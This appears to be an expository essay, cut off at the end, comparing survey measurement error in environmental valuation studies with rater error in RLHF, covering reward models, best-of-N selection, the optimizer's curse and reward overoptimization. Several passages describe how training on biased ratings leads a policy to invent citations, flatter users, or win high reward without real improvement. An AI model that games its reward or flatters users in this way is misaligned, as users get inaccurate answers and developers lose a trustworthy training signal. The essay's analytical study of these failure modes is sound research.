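# Survey measurement error and rater error under optimization

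## How valuation surveys and AI training use human judgments

Survey measurement error is the gap between the answers people give in a survey and what the researchers wanted to measure. Rater error is the corresponding gap in AI training, where people judge a model's outputs and developers use those judgments to change the model. Economists have worked on survey error for decades, mainly in surveys that put a money value on things no market sells, such as a cleaner river. Rater error became a practical concern when developers began training language models on human judgments. Much of the statistics is the same in both fields, but the judgments are used for different purposes, so a quality check that suits a survey may not suit a training signal.

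In a valuation survey, a household might read about a policy that would clean up nearby rivers and add 200 dollars a year to its taxes, then vote yes or no. In AI training, a rater might read two chatbot answers to the same question and pick the better one. Each judgment is quick and has little effect alone, but it matters because of how it is used afterward.

### From survey answers to a benefit figure

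For more than 40 years, the US Environmental Protection Agency has weighed the costs and benefits of its Clean Water Act rules. Factories and treatment plants can estimate the costs they bear, but many of the benefits have no price, so economists use surveys to estimate their value. For *Valuing Changes in Aquatic Biodiversity and Recreation with a Nationwide Survey*, Moore, Parthum and colleagues (2026) invited 10,216 members of a national panel, and 6,567 completed the survey.

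Each respondent faced six policies, one at a time. The screen showed a map of the region, its distance from the respondent's home, and two scores for its lakes, rivers and streams. The recreation score rates how suitable the water is for boating, fishing and swimming. The biodiversity score compares the number of small bottom-dwelling animals in the water with the number that would live there under the best possible conditions. A policy would raise either score by up to seven points and cost the household between 20 and 1,145 dollars a year in extra taxes for five years. The respondent voted for the policy or for leaving things as they were.

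Nobody in this survey names a value. The economists infer it from how the votes shift as the improvement and the cost vary. In its simplest form the model is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(\alpha q - \lambda c), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $q$ is the improvement in points, $c$ is the yearly cost, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights that the economists estimate from the votes. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A household is equally likely to vote either way when $\alpha q = \lambda c$, so the ratio $\alpha/\lambda$ gives the value of one point in dollars. Moore and colleagues fitted a richer version, in which the weights differ between households and the value of an improvement falls with distance. Their preferred estimate for a household's home watershed is 10.70 dollars a year for one more point of biodiversity and 6.11 dollars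 for one more point of recreation.

An analyst can then multiply the value per household by the number of households and the size of the improvement. In an invented example, a rule would add two points of biodiversity in a watershed with a million households, and the benefit would come to roughly 21 million dollars a year. That figure, which summarizes thousands of votes, goes into the cost-benefit analysis beside the cost of complying with the rule.

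The figure is an estimate of something quite specific. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, define true willingness to pay as the most money a person could give up for the change and be exactly as well off as before. In symbols,

$$U(P, Q_0, m) = U(P, Q_1, m - \text{WTP}),$$

where $U$ is the highest level of well-being the person can reach given prices $P$, environmental quality $Q$ and income $m$, and quality improves from $Q_0$ to $Q_1$. The trouble is that nobody can observe this number. It is the amount that leaves a person indifferent, and indifference is a state of mind. A respondent may also vote yes to a cost that he or she would refuse to pay in reality, an error that economists call hypothetical bias. Moore and colleagues tried to limit it by screening: they dropped 45 respondents who voted for every policy and then disagreed that they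 had voted as if their household would face the costs.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A chatbot starts as a base policy, written $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$: a language model that assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ for a prompt $x$. Developers sample pairs of outputs from it, or from models like it, and raters choose the better of each pair. The developers then train a reward model, usually another language model, to predict the choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard pipeline (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Its usual statistical core is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

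$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $r$ is the score the reward model gives. If two outputs have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either. An output that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities.

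The economists fitted this same curve to votes about rivers, and both models are random utility models. The survey includes a price, so its values are in dollars. A comparison of two chatbot answers has no price, so the reward measures only how strongly raters tend to favor one answer over another.

With a reward model in hand, developers can use it in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-N. The policy produces $N$ candidate outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

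$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_N \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The model itself stays as it was. Only the selection changes what the user sees, and a larger $N$ makes the selection harsher.

The other way is to train the policy. It produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable, over many rounds. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the base policy, so that the objective for each prompt becomes

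$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The term on the right is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats. If training leads a policy to give the same answer every time, and the base policy gave that answer once in a hundred tries, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

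The constant $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure. A large $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from its starting point to increase the reward, while a small one keeps it close. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the opposite convention, multiplying the penalty by $\beta$ instead of $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ there means weak pressure. Some developers also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization, which turns the raters' choices directly into a training loss for the policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this method as a simplification of the pipeline.

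### Random error and shared bias

Bishop and Boyle use an archer to explain the two ways a measurement can go wrong. The archer is reliable if the arrows land close together and valid if they center on the bull's-eye. In their shorthand, reliability is about variance and validity is about bias. A tight group in the upper left corner of the target is reliable but invalid, while arrows scattered evenly around the center are valid but unreliable.

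The same split works for a single rating. Write the rating that person $i$ gives to output $y$ on prompt $x$ as

$$R_i(x,y) = v(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon_i(x,y).$$

Here $v$ is the true value, meaning the output's actual quality. The shared bias $b$ is the error that most raters make in the same direction on the same kind of output. If answers with impressive citations get too much credit because hardly any raters have time to look the citations up, the excess credit is part of $b$. The random error $\varepsilon_i$, such as a misclick, differs from one judgment to the next and averages to zero. For a survey, $v$ is actual willingness to pay, and $b$ and $\varepsilon_i$ have the same meanings.

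Averaging reduces the random error but leaves $b$ unchanged. The standard error of a mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers and $n$ is their number, so going from 100 respondents to 10,000 makes the random part ten times smaller. More data doesn't remove $b$ from a reward model either. If the random errors follow the distribution that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a reward model that fits unlimited comparisons perfectly recovers $v + b$, up to a constant, and cannot separate $v$ from $b$.

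Reliability also has a numerical form, the share of the observed variance that is not random error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v+b)}{\mathrm{Var}(v+b)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)},$$

provided that the random error is unrelated to the rest. If $v+b$ has a variance of 4 across outputs and $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. The formula gives the same 0.8 whether the 4 comes almost entirely from real differences in quality or almost entirely from bias.

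AI researchers have begun to borrow this vocabulary. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation, in which they include choosing the better of two AI responses, is measurement and that teams should assess it as such. In their reading of the research, teams mostly judge annotations by whether the annotators agree. They call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, since annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way.

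The value $v$ may not be a single number, although it is written as one. Two households can value the same river differently and both be right, and valuation surveys are designed to average over such differences. Two raters who disagree about a poem may likewise have different tastes, with neither in error. Harvey and colleagues note that the "ground truth" behind an annotation can be contested, or may not exist in one agreed form. This is a small problem for questions with a factual answer but a larger one for style and tone, where $v$ is best read as the value of the output to the people the system serves.

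### What a score does to the thing it measures

If every household surveyed about a river overstates its willingness to pay by a fifth, the estimate is a fifth too high, but the river and its fish and insects do not change in response to the answers. An analyst who later learned the size of the error could correct the estimate.

Training changes a policy in response to its scores. Suppose that one in ten of the base policy's answers contains an impressive but invented citation, and that raters give each such answer one point too many. Averaged over all answers, the ratings are too high by a tenth of a point, which is tolerable if they are only used to measure how good the model is. But training on those ratings rewards the policy for inventing citations, and if the habit spreads to every answer, the average error becomes a full point. The error grows because the mix of answers shifts toward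 those the raters misjudge, even though their judgment has not worsened. Training can strengthen sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, in the same way.

An agency also selects on a number that contains error if it estimates the benefits of twenty possible rules and adopts the one with the highest estimate. But it chooses once, from a short list that people drew up for other reasons. A training run compares a vast number of outputs, and earlier updates have already shifted the model toward outputs that scored well.

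### Where the scores come from in 2026

Human raters are now one of several sources of reward. Developers still use them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the output instead, by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running tests. The output usually earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails (*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls such checkable rewards the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

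Much of what people ask chatbots to do has no reference answer. For these open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent shift toward rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one by one. Shan and Shao write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. According to the technical report on the Chinese model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developers used simple rules and test cases for tasks that were easy to check. For other tasks, they dropped the conventional reward model and had the model itself judge outputs with rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations.

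None of this removes the error terms. An AI judge has its own $b$, part of which it may have learned from people, and a judge that returns the same verdict every time can be highly reliable but wrong. When there are few human annotations, each one arguably matters more, since any habit the annotators share can spread to every output the judge scores. Automatic checks are the safest of these rewards, but a check on the final answer gives full marks to a correct result reached through faulty reasoning.

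Bishop and Boyle write that some bias in a survey is nearly always unavoidable, and that how much is acceptable depends on what the estimate is for. This standard is sensible when the estimate is for a cost-benefit table. When the estimate is a target for AI training, it is an open question why ratings that would pass a survey researcher's reliability tests can still do damage, and under what conditions they do not.

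## What survey error does to a valuation estimate

A river survey can produce a figure with a tiny margin of error that is nowhere near what households would really pay. Bishop and Boyle explain how by splitting the error of an estimate into two parts. If a positive error means an overestimate, the split is

$$\widehat{\text{WTP}} - \text{WTP} = e_{\text{sampling}} + e_{\text{measurement}},$$

where $\widehat{\text{WTP}}$ is the survey's average and WTP is the true average in the population. Sampling error arises because the economists reached some households and missed others, and with a properly drawn sample it averages to zero over repeated surveys. Measurement error comes from the method and from the many choices economists make in applying it. If it does not average to zero, the estimate is biased.

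Poor measurement can also add scatter without adding bias. If a survey describes the policy confusingly, respondents fill the gaps with their own assumptions and their answers spread out, but the mean may not change. A larger sample makes up for scatter, whatever its source, but not for bias. Suppose that true willingness to pay is 100 dollars per household, that people overstate it by 35% on average, and that their answers have a standard deviation of 200 dollars. With 10,000 respondents the standard error is 2 dollars, so the economists would report 135 dollars, give or take 4, a range far above the true value.

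### How economists test a survey

Reliability is easier to check than validity, because you can see whether a measurement repeats without knowing the true value. In a test–retest study, economists run the same survey at two dates and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If they return to the same people too soon, respondents may repeat the answers they remember, but if they wait longer, conditions may change. Bishop and Boyle cite a survey on an oil spill in Spain that gave a significantly higher value in 2006 than in 2009. Spain was deep in recession by 2009, and the researchers attributed the difference to the economy rather than the survey.

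The test is also easier to pass with a noisy survey. Suppose the first round gives an estimate of 100 dollars and the second gives 140. If each estimate has a standard error of 5 dollars, the gap is far too large to be chance, and the survey fails. If each has a standard error of 30 dollars, chance could easily explain the gap, and the survey passes.

Most of this testing has been on contingent valuation, the older kind of valuation survey, in which people value one described change as a whole. The retest results have been favorable, and Bishop and Boyle know of no study that contradicts them and no case in which the standard errors were a problem. But these findings don't show how large any bias is, because people who overstate their values by a third in March can overstate them by a third again in September.

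Economists have to judge validity from indirect evidence. Content validity is a judgment about whether a study's procedures, including the scenario, sample, form of payment and statistics, are suited to measuring the true value. Much of the shared guidance on procedure goes back to 1993, when an expert panel published guidelines for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency. The panel recommended asking valuation questions as a referendum and reminding people of their budgets. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, judge that the referendum format has lasted well. The panel's advice to interview people in person, which predates internet surveys, never caught on. The 2017 paper's updated recommendations also cover choice experiments, in which the features of a policy vary from question to question,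 as in the national water survey by Moore and colleagues.

Construct validity depends on whether the results fit what theory predicts. Fewer people should agree to pay as the cost rises, and few if any contingent valuation studies have failed that test. Willingness to pay should usually rise with income and with the size of the improvement, and many studies pass those tests too. But these tests would not detect a uniform overstatement, because if every household inflated its value by 35%, support would still fall with cost and rise with income.

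Researchers can also check construct validity by comparing survey values with values inferred from behavior, such as what people spend to travel to a lake. According to the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a 1996 comparison by Carson and colleagues covered 616 estimates from 83 studies. Bishop and Boyle report that the average ratio of survey values to behavior-based values was 0.89, so the survey values were slightly lower on average. They find this encouraging but point out that two methods can agree because both are biased in the same direction.

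The most direct evidence comes from tests of criterion validity, in which economists compare survey answers with a measure they already trust, usually real payments. Johnston and colleagues describe an early test from 1979, in which Bishop and Heberlein made hunters real cash offers for their goose-hunting permits. The hunters' stated selling prices were about 60% too high. A criterion test can still miss errors, because two errors in a survey may cancel out and the cash experiment may also be flawed.

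Bishop and Boyle conclude that no fixed amount of variance makes a survey unreliable and no fixed amount of bias makes it invalid, so analysts must weigh all the evidence together. They also argue that a biased estimate can be useful, particularly if the bias is small and its direction is known. For example, if a project's estimated benefits exceed its cost and the estimate is probably too low, the true benefits probably exceed the cost by even more.

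### How much people overstate

Murphy, Allen and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* covers 28 studies that measured willingness to pay both hypothetically and with real money, using the same method for each. Across the studies' 83 comparisons, the ratio of stated to actual value had a median of 1.35 and a mean of 2.60, and ranged from 0.76 to 25.08. The ten largest ratios, which average 10.3, account for most of the difference between the median and the mean. The other 73 average 1.54. The common belief that people overstate by a factor of two or three matches the mean, but it is well above the overstatement in a typical comparison.

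An agency with a single survey can't rely much on the median, because it doesn't know whether its survey is one of the ten. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the extreme cases, but they did find that the ratio grows with the amount people state. Their simplest model predicts almost no bias at a stated value of 10 dollars, a ratio of 1.5 at 21.50 dollars, and a ratio of 2 at 32.50 dollars.

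Other meta-analyses give a similar picture, though they disagree on many details. An earlier one, by List and Gallet (2001), is the source of the highest figure in the range of 35% to 200% overstatement given in Fitzgerald (2026), *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*. When Murphy and colleagues reworked List and Gallet's data, they found that one of the main conclusions depended on two extreme values from a single study. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on 131 studies, and the university's summary, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), reports that people overstated by a factor of about two on average. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 462 comparisons from 87 studies and found a mean ratio of 2.11 and a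 median of 1.41. That median is close to the earlier median of 1.35, despite being based on more than five times as many comparisons. The datasets overlap, however, so the similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The size of the bias also depends on what people are valuing. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated their willingness to pay by an average of only 21% across 77 studies. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed the smaller literature on choice experiments. Those studies often found negligible bias in health choices and significant bias in transport and consumer choices, while the environmental results were mixed. In many studies, the bias affected total willingness to pay, or how often people chose to buy at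 all, but not how they traded one feature against another.

One experiment in that review suggests a reason. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter asked some people about contributing to a wildlife campaign and others about a voucher. The hypothetical answers were significantly biased for the campaign but not for the voucher. The researchers proposed that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and in a survey they can do so without giving any money. They added that the same motive may inflate real donations to a good cause, in which case even the cash benchmark is too high.

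Bishop and Boyle have a broader objection to the cash experiments. In many of them, researchers stressed to respondents that their answers would have no consequences and that they would never have to pay. In a good policy survey, respondents learn that officials will consider the results, and the government could really impose the payment. Bishop and Boyle cite growing evidence that the bias disappears when a survey has real consequences, binding payments and a format that rewards honest answers. They also know of five comparisons between contingent valuation surveys and actual referendums, and the surveys did well in all five. The objection is serious, but binding payments remove much of what makes a survey hypothetical, so the evidence applies to ordinary surveys only to the extent that respondents believe their answers count.

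Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, takes the opposite view. Hausman had thought the method dubious twenty years earlier, but by 2012 agreed with the economist Peter Diamond that it was hopeless. Hausman objects to hypothetical bias, to answers that hardly respond to the size of the improvement, and to the wide gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. Hausman believes that respondents often have no stable preferences and make up their answers on the spot, and argues that the surveys should have zero weight in public decisions until researchers solve these problems. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) replies that dismissing the method is unwarranted, but does not claim that the debate is settled.

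The charge that respondents invent answers seems to me the more damaging one. An analyst can in principle correct for a ratio of 1.35, but has nothing to correct toward when a respondent has no settled value.

### What a biased estimate costs

Suppose that a cleanup is really worth 10 million dollars to the public and that a survey with the median bias values it at 13.5 million. An agency adopts the project if the measured benefit exceeds the cost. Whether the bias does any harm depends on what that cost is (all figures are in millions of dollars):

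| Cost | Measured net benefit | Decision | True net benefit | Loss from a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | Adopt | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | Adopt | −2 | 2 |
| 13.4 | 0.1 | Adopt | −3.4 | 3.4 |
| 15 | −1.5 | Reject | −5 | 0 |

If the project costs 8 million, the agency makes the right choice despite the error in its estimate. If it costs 12 million, the agency approves a project it should have rejected, and the public loses 2 million. The loss grows as the cost approaches 13.5 million. Above that, the agency rejects the project and nothing is lost.

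So the loss can never exceed the bias. Let $B$ be the true benefit, $b$ the bias and $C$ the cost. The agency adopts the project when $B + b > C$, and adopting it is a mistake when $C > B$. In that case

$$\text{loss} = C - B < b.$$

If the bias is negative, it can lead us to reject a good project, and by the same reasoning the forgone gain $B - C$ is at most $|b|$. The same limit applies to random error, with the total error of the estimate in place of $b$.

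The expected loss is smaller still. If the cost were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 million dollars, the agency would decide wrongly 17.5% of the time and lose 1.75 million on average when it did, for an expected loss of about 0.31 million. In general, the expected loss is $b^2/(2L)$, where $b$ is the bias and $L$ is the width of the range of costs. Halving the bias therefore cuts the expected loss to a quarter, which supports Bishop and Boyle's tolerance of small biases.

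This limit applies when the agency compares a single project's estimated value with that project's cost. Picking the project that looks best out of many surveyed is riskier, because its value is more likely than the others' to have been overestimated.

### Remedies for an error that stays put

The simplest remedy is a calibration factor. Economists estimate the ratio of stated to actual value where they can observe both, then divide later survey results by it. Dividing 13.5 million dollars by 1.35 recovers the true value of 10 million. But it is hard to know which factor to use. Murphy and colleagues mention that NOAA used a factor of two, which here would give 6.75 million. The agency would then reject the project that costs 8 million and forgo a gain of 2 million.

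Other remedies work on the answers themselves. In a certainty follow-up, respondents rate how sure they are of their vote, and the analyst can count an unsure yes as a no. With "cheap talk", researchers tell people before the vote that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, and ask them not to. In Penn and Hu's data, as Crane reports them, cheap talk reduced the bias by 41%, stressing that the answers matter reduced it by 95%, and certainty follow-ups reduced it by 99%.

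Those last two figures are probably too optimistic as a guide to any single survey. Atozou and colleagues found that the mean ratio was still 1.42 in comparisons with a remedy, compared with 2.52 in those without one, although the median with a remedy was only 1.08. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues recommend using at least one remedy in every choice experiment.

The reason that consequences matter is easy to show. Imagine a vote on a cleanup that would cost each household $c$ in taxes, and suppose that one household's yes raises the chance of adoption by a small amount $\Delta p$. To that household, voting yes is worth

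$$\Delta p \,(\text{WTP} - c).$$

This is positive only if the household values the cleanup at more than $c$, so an honest vote is also the best vote. If $\Delta p$ is zero, the expression is zero, and the household has nothing to gain from honesty. Johnston and colleagues call a survey consequential if respondents see some chance that their answers will influence the decision and that they will have to pay. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for honest answers to be the best strategy.

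A single yes or no gives little information about how much a person would pay, and Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that the resulting estimates can be imprecise and unreliable. Economists who choose the yes-or-no format accept more random error in the hope of less bias, and they can reduce the random error by surveying more people.

A calibration factor from one set of studies helps with the next survey only if people overstate by about as much as before. That is a reasonable assumption for households that answer once and never learn how the analyst adjusted their answers. It would be less reasonable if respondents knew that the analyst would halve their figures, since anyone who badly wanted the cleanup could double theirs.

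Even a stable bias can mislead when researchers want to measure a difference. Fitzgerald's example is an experiment on whether a sustainability label makes people willing to pay more for a food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shoppers using real money pay $5 for the plain product and $5.50 for the labeled one, while hypothetical shoppers say they would pay $5 and $6.50. A test on the plain product would find no hypothetical bias, yet the survey would make the label look three times as valuable as it is. When Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments, the bias in the average and the bias in the difference sometimes had opposite signs. Comparisons of AI outputs also measure differences, so a rater's average error is a poor guide to how misleading those comparisons can be.

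### When people have a stake in the answers

Survey error is no longer fixed once someone, starting with the respondents, can gain by changing the result. If a survey asks about a voluntary donation instead of a tax, saying yes may help to get the project started without obliging anyone to pay. The OECD says this gives respondents a strong incentive to overstate their willingness to pay in the survey and then free-ride when donations are collected. It reports a study by Foster and colleagues that compared real donations to an appeal for an endangered bird with survey values for similar causes. Free-riding may have explained as much of the gap as the hypothetical questions did. If so, some of what economists count as hypothetical bias arises because the donations are too low a benchmark, since people gave less than the bird was worth to them.

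Incentives can also push answers down. Schmidt and Bijmolt note that consumers may answer strategically if they suspect a company will use the survey to set prices. Economists try to remove such incentives through the payment rule. Under one design, a project goes ahead only if donations reach a threshold, and donors get refunds if it doesn't. A low offer therefore risks losing the project. This design worked in one field study that the OECD cites but made no difference in another, where many respondents doubted that donations would reach the threshold.

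Sponsors can have far more at stake than respondents. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and that year a US appeals court ruled that damages could include the value people place on nature they may never visit. Only surveys can measure such value. The federal government and the State of Alaska each commissioned contingent valuation studies for the litigation. After the settlement in 1991, consultants for Exxon compiled evidence that the method could not measure such value, and NOAA responded by setting up its expert panel. The panel concluded that the surveys could be reliable enough for courts to use as a starting point in assessing damages.

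A sponsor can influence an estimate without falsifying anything. Bishop and Boyle list several design choices on which theory and past studies give no clear guidance, such as whether people should pay monthly or yearly and whether to measure value per individual or per household. These choices can change the result. A sponsor who piloted several defensible designs and kept the most favorable one would be selecting for error, even if every respondent answered honestly. Published guidelines limit this practice, and the opposing side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look for it.

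Since October 2012, Medicare, the US federal health insurance program mainly for older people, has tied part of its payments to hospitals to what patients say in a survey about their stay, which makes the scores a target year after year. Some of the questions were about how well the staff had controlled the patient's pain. Critics worried that hospitals would raise their scores by prescribing more opioids, which could please patients while harming them. The payment formula could reward this even if patients' answers were perfectly repeatable. The agency that runs Medicare said it knew of no scientific study linking the questions to prescribing, but it removed them from the formula starting with the 2018 fiscal year.

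## Random rating error when the top-rated option is chosen

Suppose an agency surveys households about three possible river cleanups and adopts the one with the highest estimated value. Each cleanup is really worth 100 dollars per household, and each survey is unbiased with a standard error of 10 dollars. The highest of the three estimates still averages 108.50 dollars, because the agency is picking the one whose error happened to be highest.

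Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best one then usually has the highest estimate. If the true values are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, since a simulation error in the original paper had made the disappointment look much smaller (0.22 instead of 0.54, for example).

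So selection can bias valuation surveys. With twenty equally good cleanups instead of three, the highest estimate would average almost 119 dollars. If the cleanup with the highest estimate cost 110 dollars per household, it would usually pass a cost-benefit test that it should fail.

An agency can overestimate the value of a cleanup and still make a good choice. If all the cleanups are equally good, it loses nothing whichever one it picks. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the estimate from the loss from a wrong choice, for companies that test several versions of a product and deploy the best performer. Suppose cleanup A is worth 100 dollars and B is worth 90, but the surveys put A at 95 and B at 102. The agency picks B and loses 10 dollars of value by not choosing A. Its estimate is 12 dollars above what B is worth, but only 2 dollars above what A is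 worth. In the paper's simulations, no correction was best for every purpose. Taking the highest estimate worked well for choosing an option. For predicting how the winner would perform, it was often better to choose on one part of the data and estimate on another, particularly when the options were nearly equal.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate toward the value expected before the survey, and moves noisier estimates a larger share of the way. This adjustment can change which option is chosen. Suppose cleanups are worth 100 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 20. One cleanup has a survey estimate of 130 dollars with a standard error of 20, and another has an estimate of 125 dollars with a standard error of 5. The adjusted estimates are 115 dollars for the first and about 123.50 for the second, so the second ranks higher. If all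 the surveys were equally noisy and the starting expectation were the same for every option, the adjustment would lower the winning estimate but leave the ranking unchanged.

### How much of the gain is real

The same reasoning applies to best-of-N. If a rater scores each of the $N$ candidates once, and we ignore shared bias for now, each rating is the true value plus random error, $s = v + \varepsilon$. We measure $v$ and $\varepsilon$ from their averages and assume they are independent and normally distributed.

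What should we expect of an output whose rating is $s$? The best straight-line prediction of $v$ from $s$ has the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(v,s)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$. Because the error is unrelated to the true value, $\mathrm{Cov}(v,s)$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(v)$, and for normal variables the straight line gives the exact conditional mean. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \rho\, s, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

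The slope $\rho$ is the reliability coefficient. Since the choice depends only on the ratings, the equation holds for the winner as well, and

$$\text{expected true gain} = \rho \times \text{expected observed gain}.$$

Animal breeders have used this result, known as the breeder's equation, since the 1930s. When a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yields, the next generation's improvement over the herd equals the parents' advantage times the heritability of milk yield, which corresponds to reliability. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the equation to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that score best.

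The observed gain is the amount by which the winner's rating exceeds the mean. On average, it is $\kappa_N$ standard deviations of the ratings, where $\kappa_N$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If the true-value variance is 1 and the reliability is 0.8, the error variance is 0.25 and the ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12.

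| Candidates | Observed gain | True gain | Overstatement | True gain with perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |

The overstatement roughly doubles between 10 candidates and 1,000, but so does the true gain. Stronger optimization therefore makes the rating a worse estimate of quality while still improving the output. The noise reduces the gain by about 11% at every $N$, because the true gain is $\sqrt{\rho}$ times what perfect ratings would achieve. Even at a reliability of 0.5, the reduction is only 29%.

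Hu and Tang tested the equation on real models. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on a large set of questions. They used a small part of the set to pick the best rewrite from each group of four, then measured how much of its lead over the others remained on the rest of the questions. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the equation predicted the remaining fraction with an average error of 0.064. When they selected on only 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained.

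If rating error is random, independent of quality and well behaved, a high reliability coefficient guarantees that increasing the number of candidates, $N$, never makes the true quality of the top-rated output worse on average, although the rating will overstate that quality.

### What "well behaved" rules out

The normal distribution matters here because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that a glitch in the rating tool adds ten points to one rating in a thousand, and that ordinary errors are a little smaller, so the total error variance is still 0.25. Reliability is still 0.8, and the error is still independent of quality. A pool of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of containing a glitched rating, and a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance. An output with a glitched rating is almost always chosen, however good or bad it is, so the true gain falls from about 2.1 with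 100 candidates to about 1.3 with 1,000.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how the effect of rating error on policies trained with a KL penalty depends on the error's distribution. An error is light-tailed if the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit. When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base policy. Intuitively, a very high score most likely comes from a good output combined with a lucky error if the tails are light, but from one enormous error if they are heavy.

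Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with light tails. On text from a chatbot, the scores of the larger model, Starling 7B, were roughly normal. This is reassuring, although they examined the scores and not the errors themselves. A bounded rating scale also rules out enormous errors. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They show that under independent normal error the gold reward must always rise with the score. In their experiments it eventually fell, so independent normal error alone cannot explain their results.

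For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove an upper limit on the expected overstatement:

$$\text{overstatement} \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)\,\ln N}.$$

For the 1,000 candidates in the table, the limit is 1.86, well above the actual 0.72, because it must also hold in cases such as candidates of equal quality, where rating error alone determines which one is chosen. Averaging four independent ratings per output cuts the error variance to a quarter and halves the limit.

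### When a reward model stores the errors

So far every candidate has received its own new rating. If a policy produced the same output again, a new rating would bring a new error, and a lucky one would probably not recur. Training can survive a great deal of noise of this kind. Consider an automatic checker that at random accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. A right answer earns a point 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so being right is worth 0.6 points on average instead of 1. In general the advantage shrinks to

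$$J = 1 - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right}).$$

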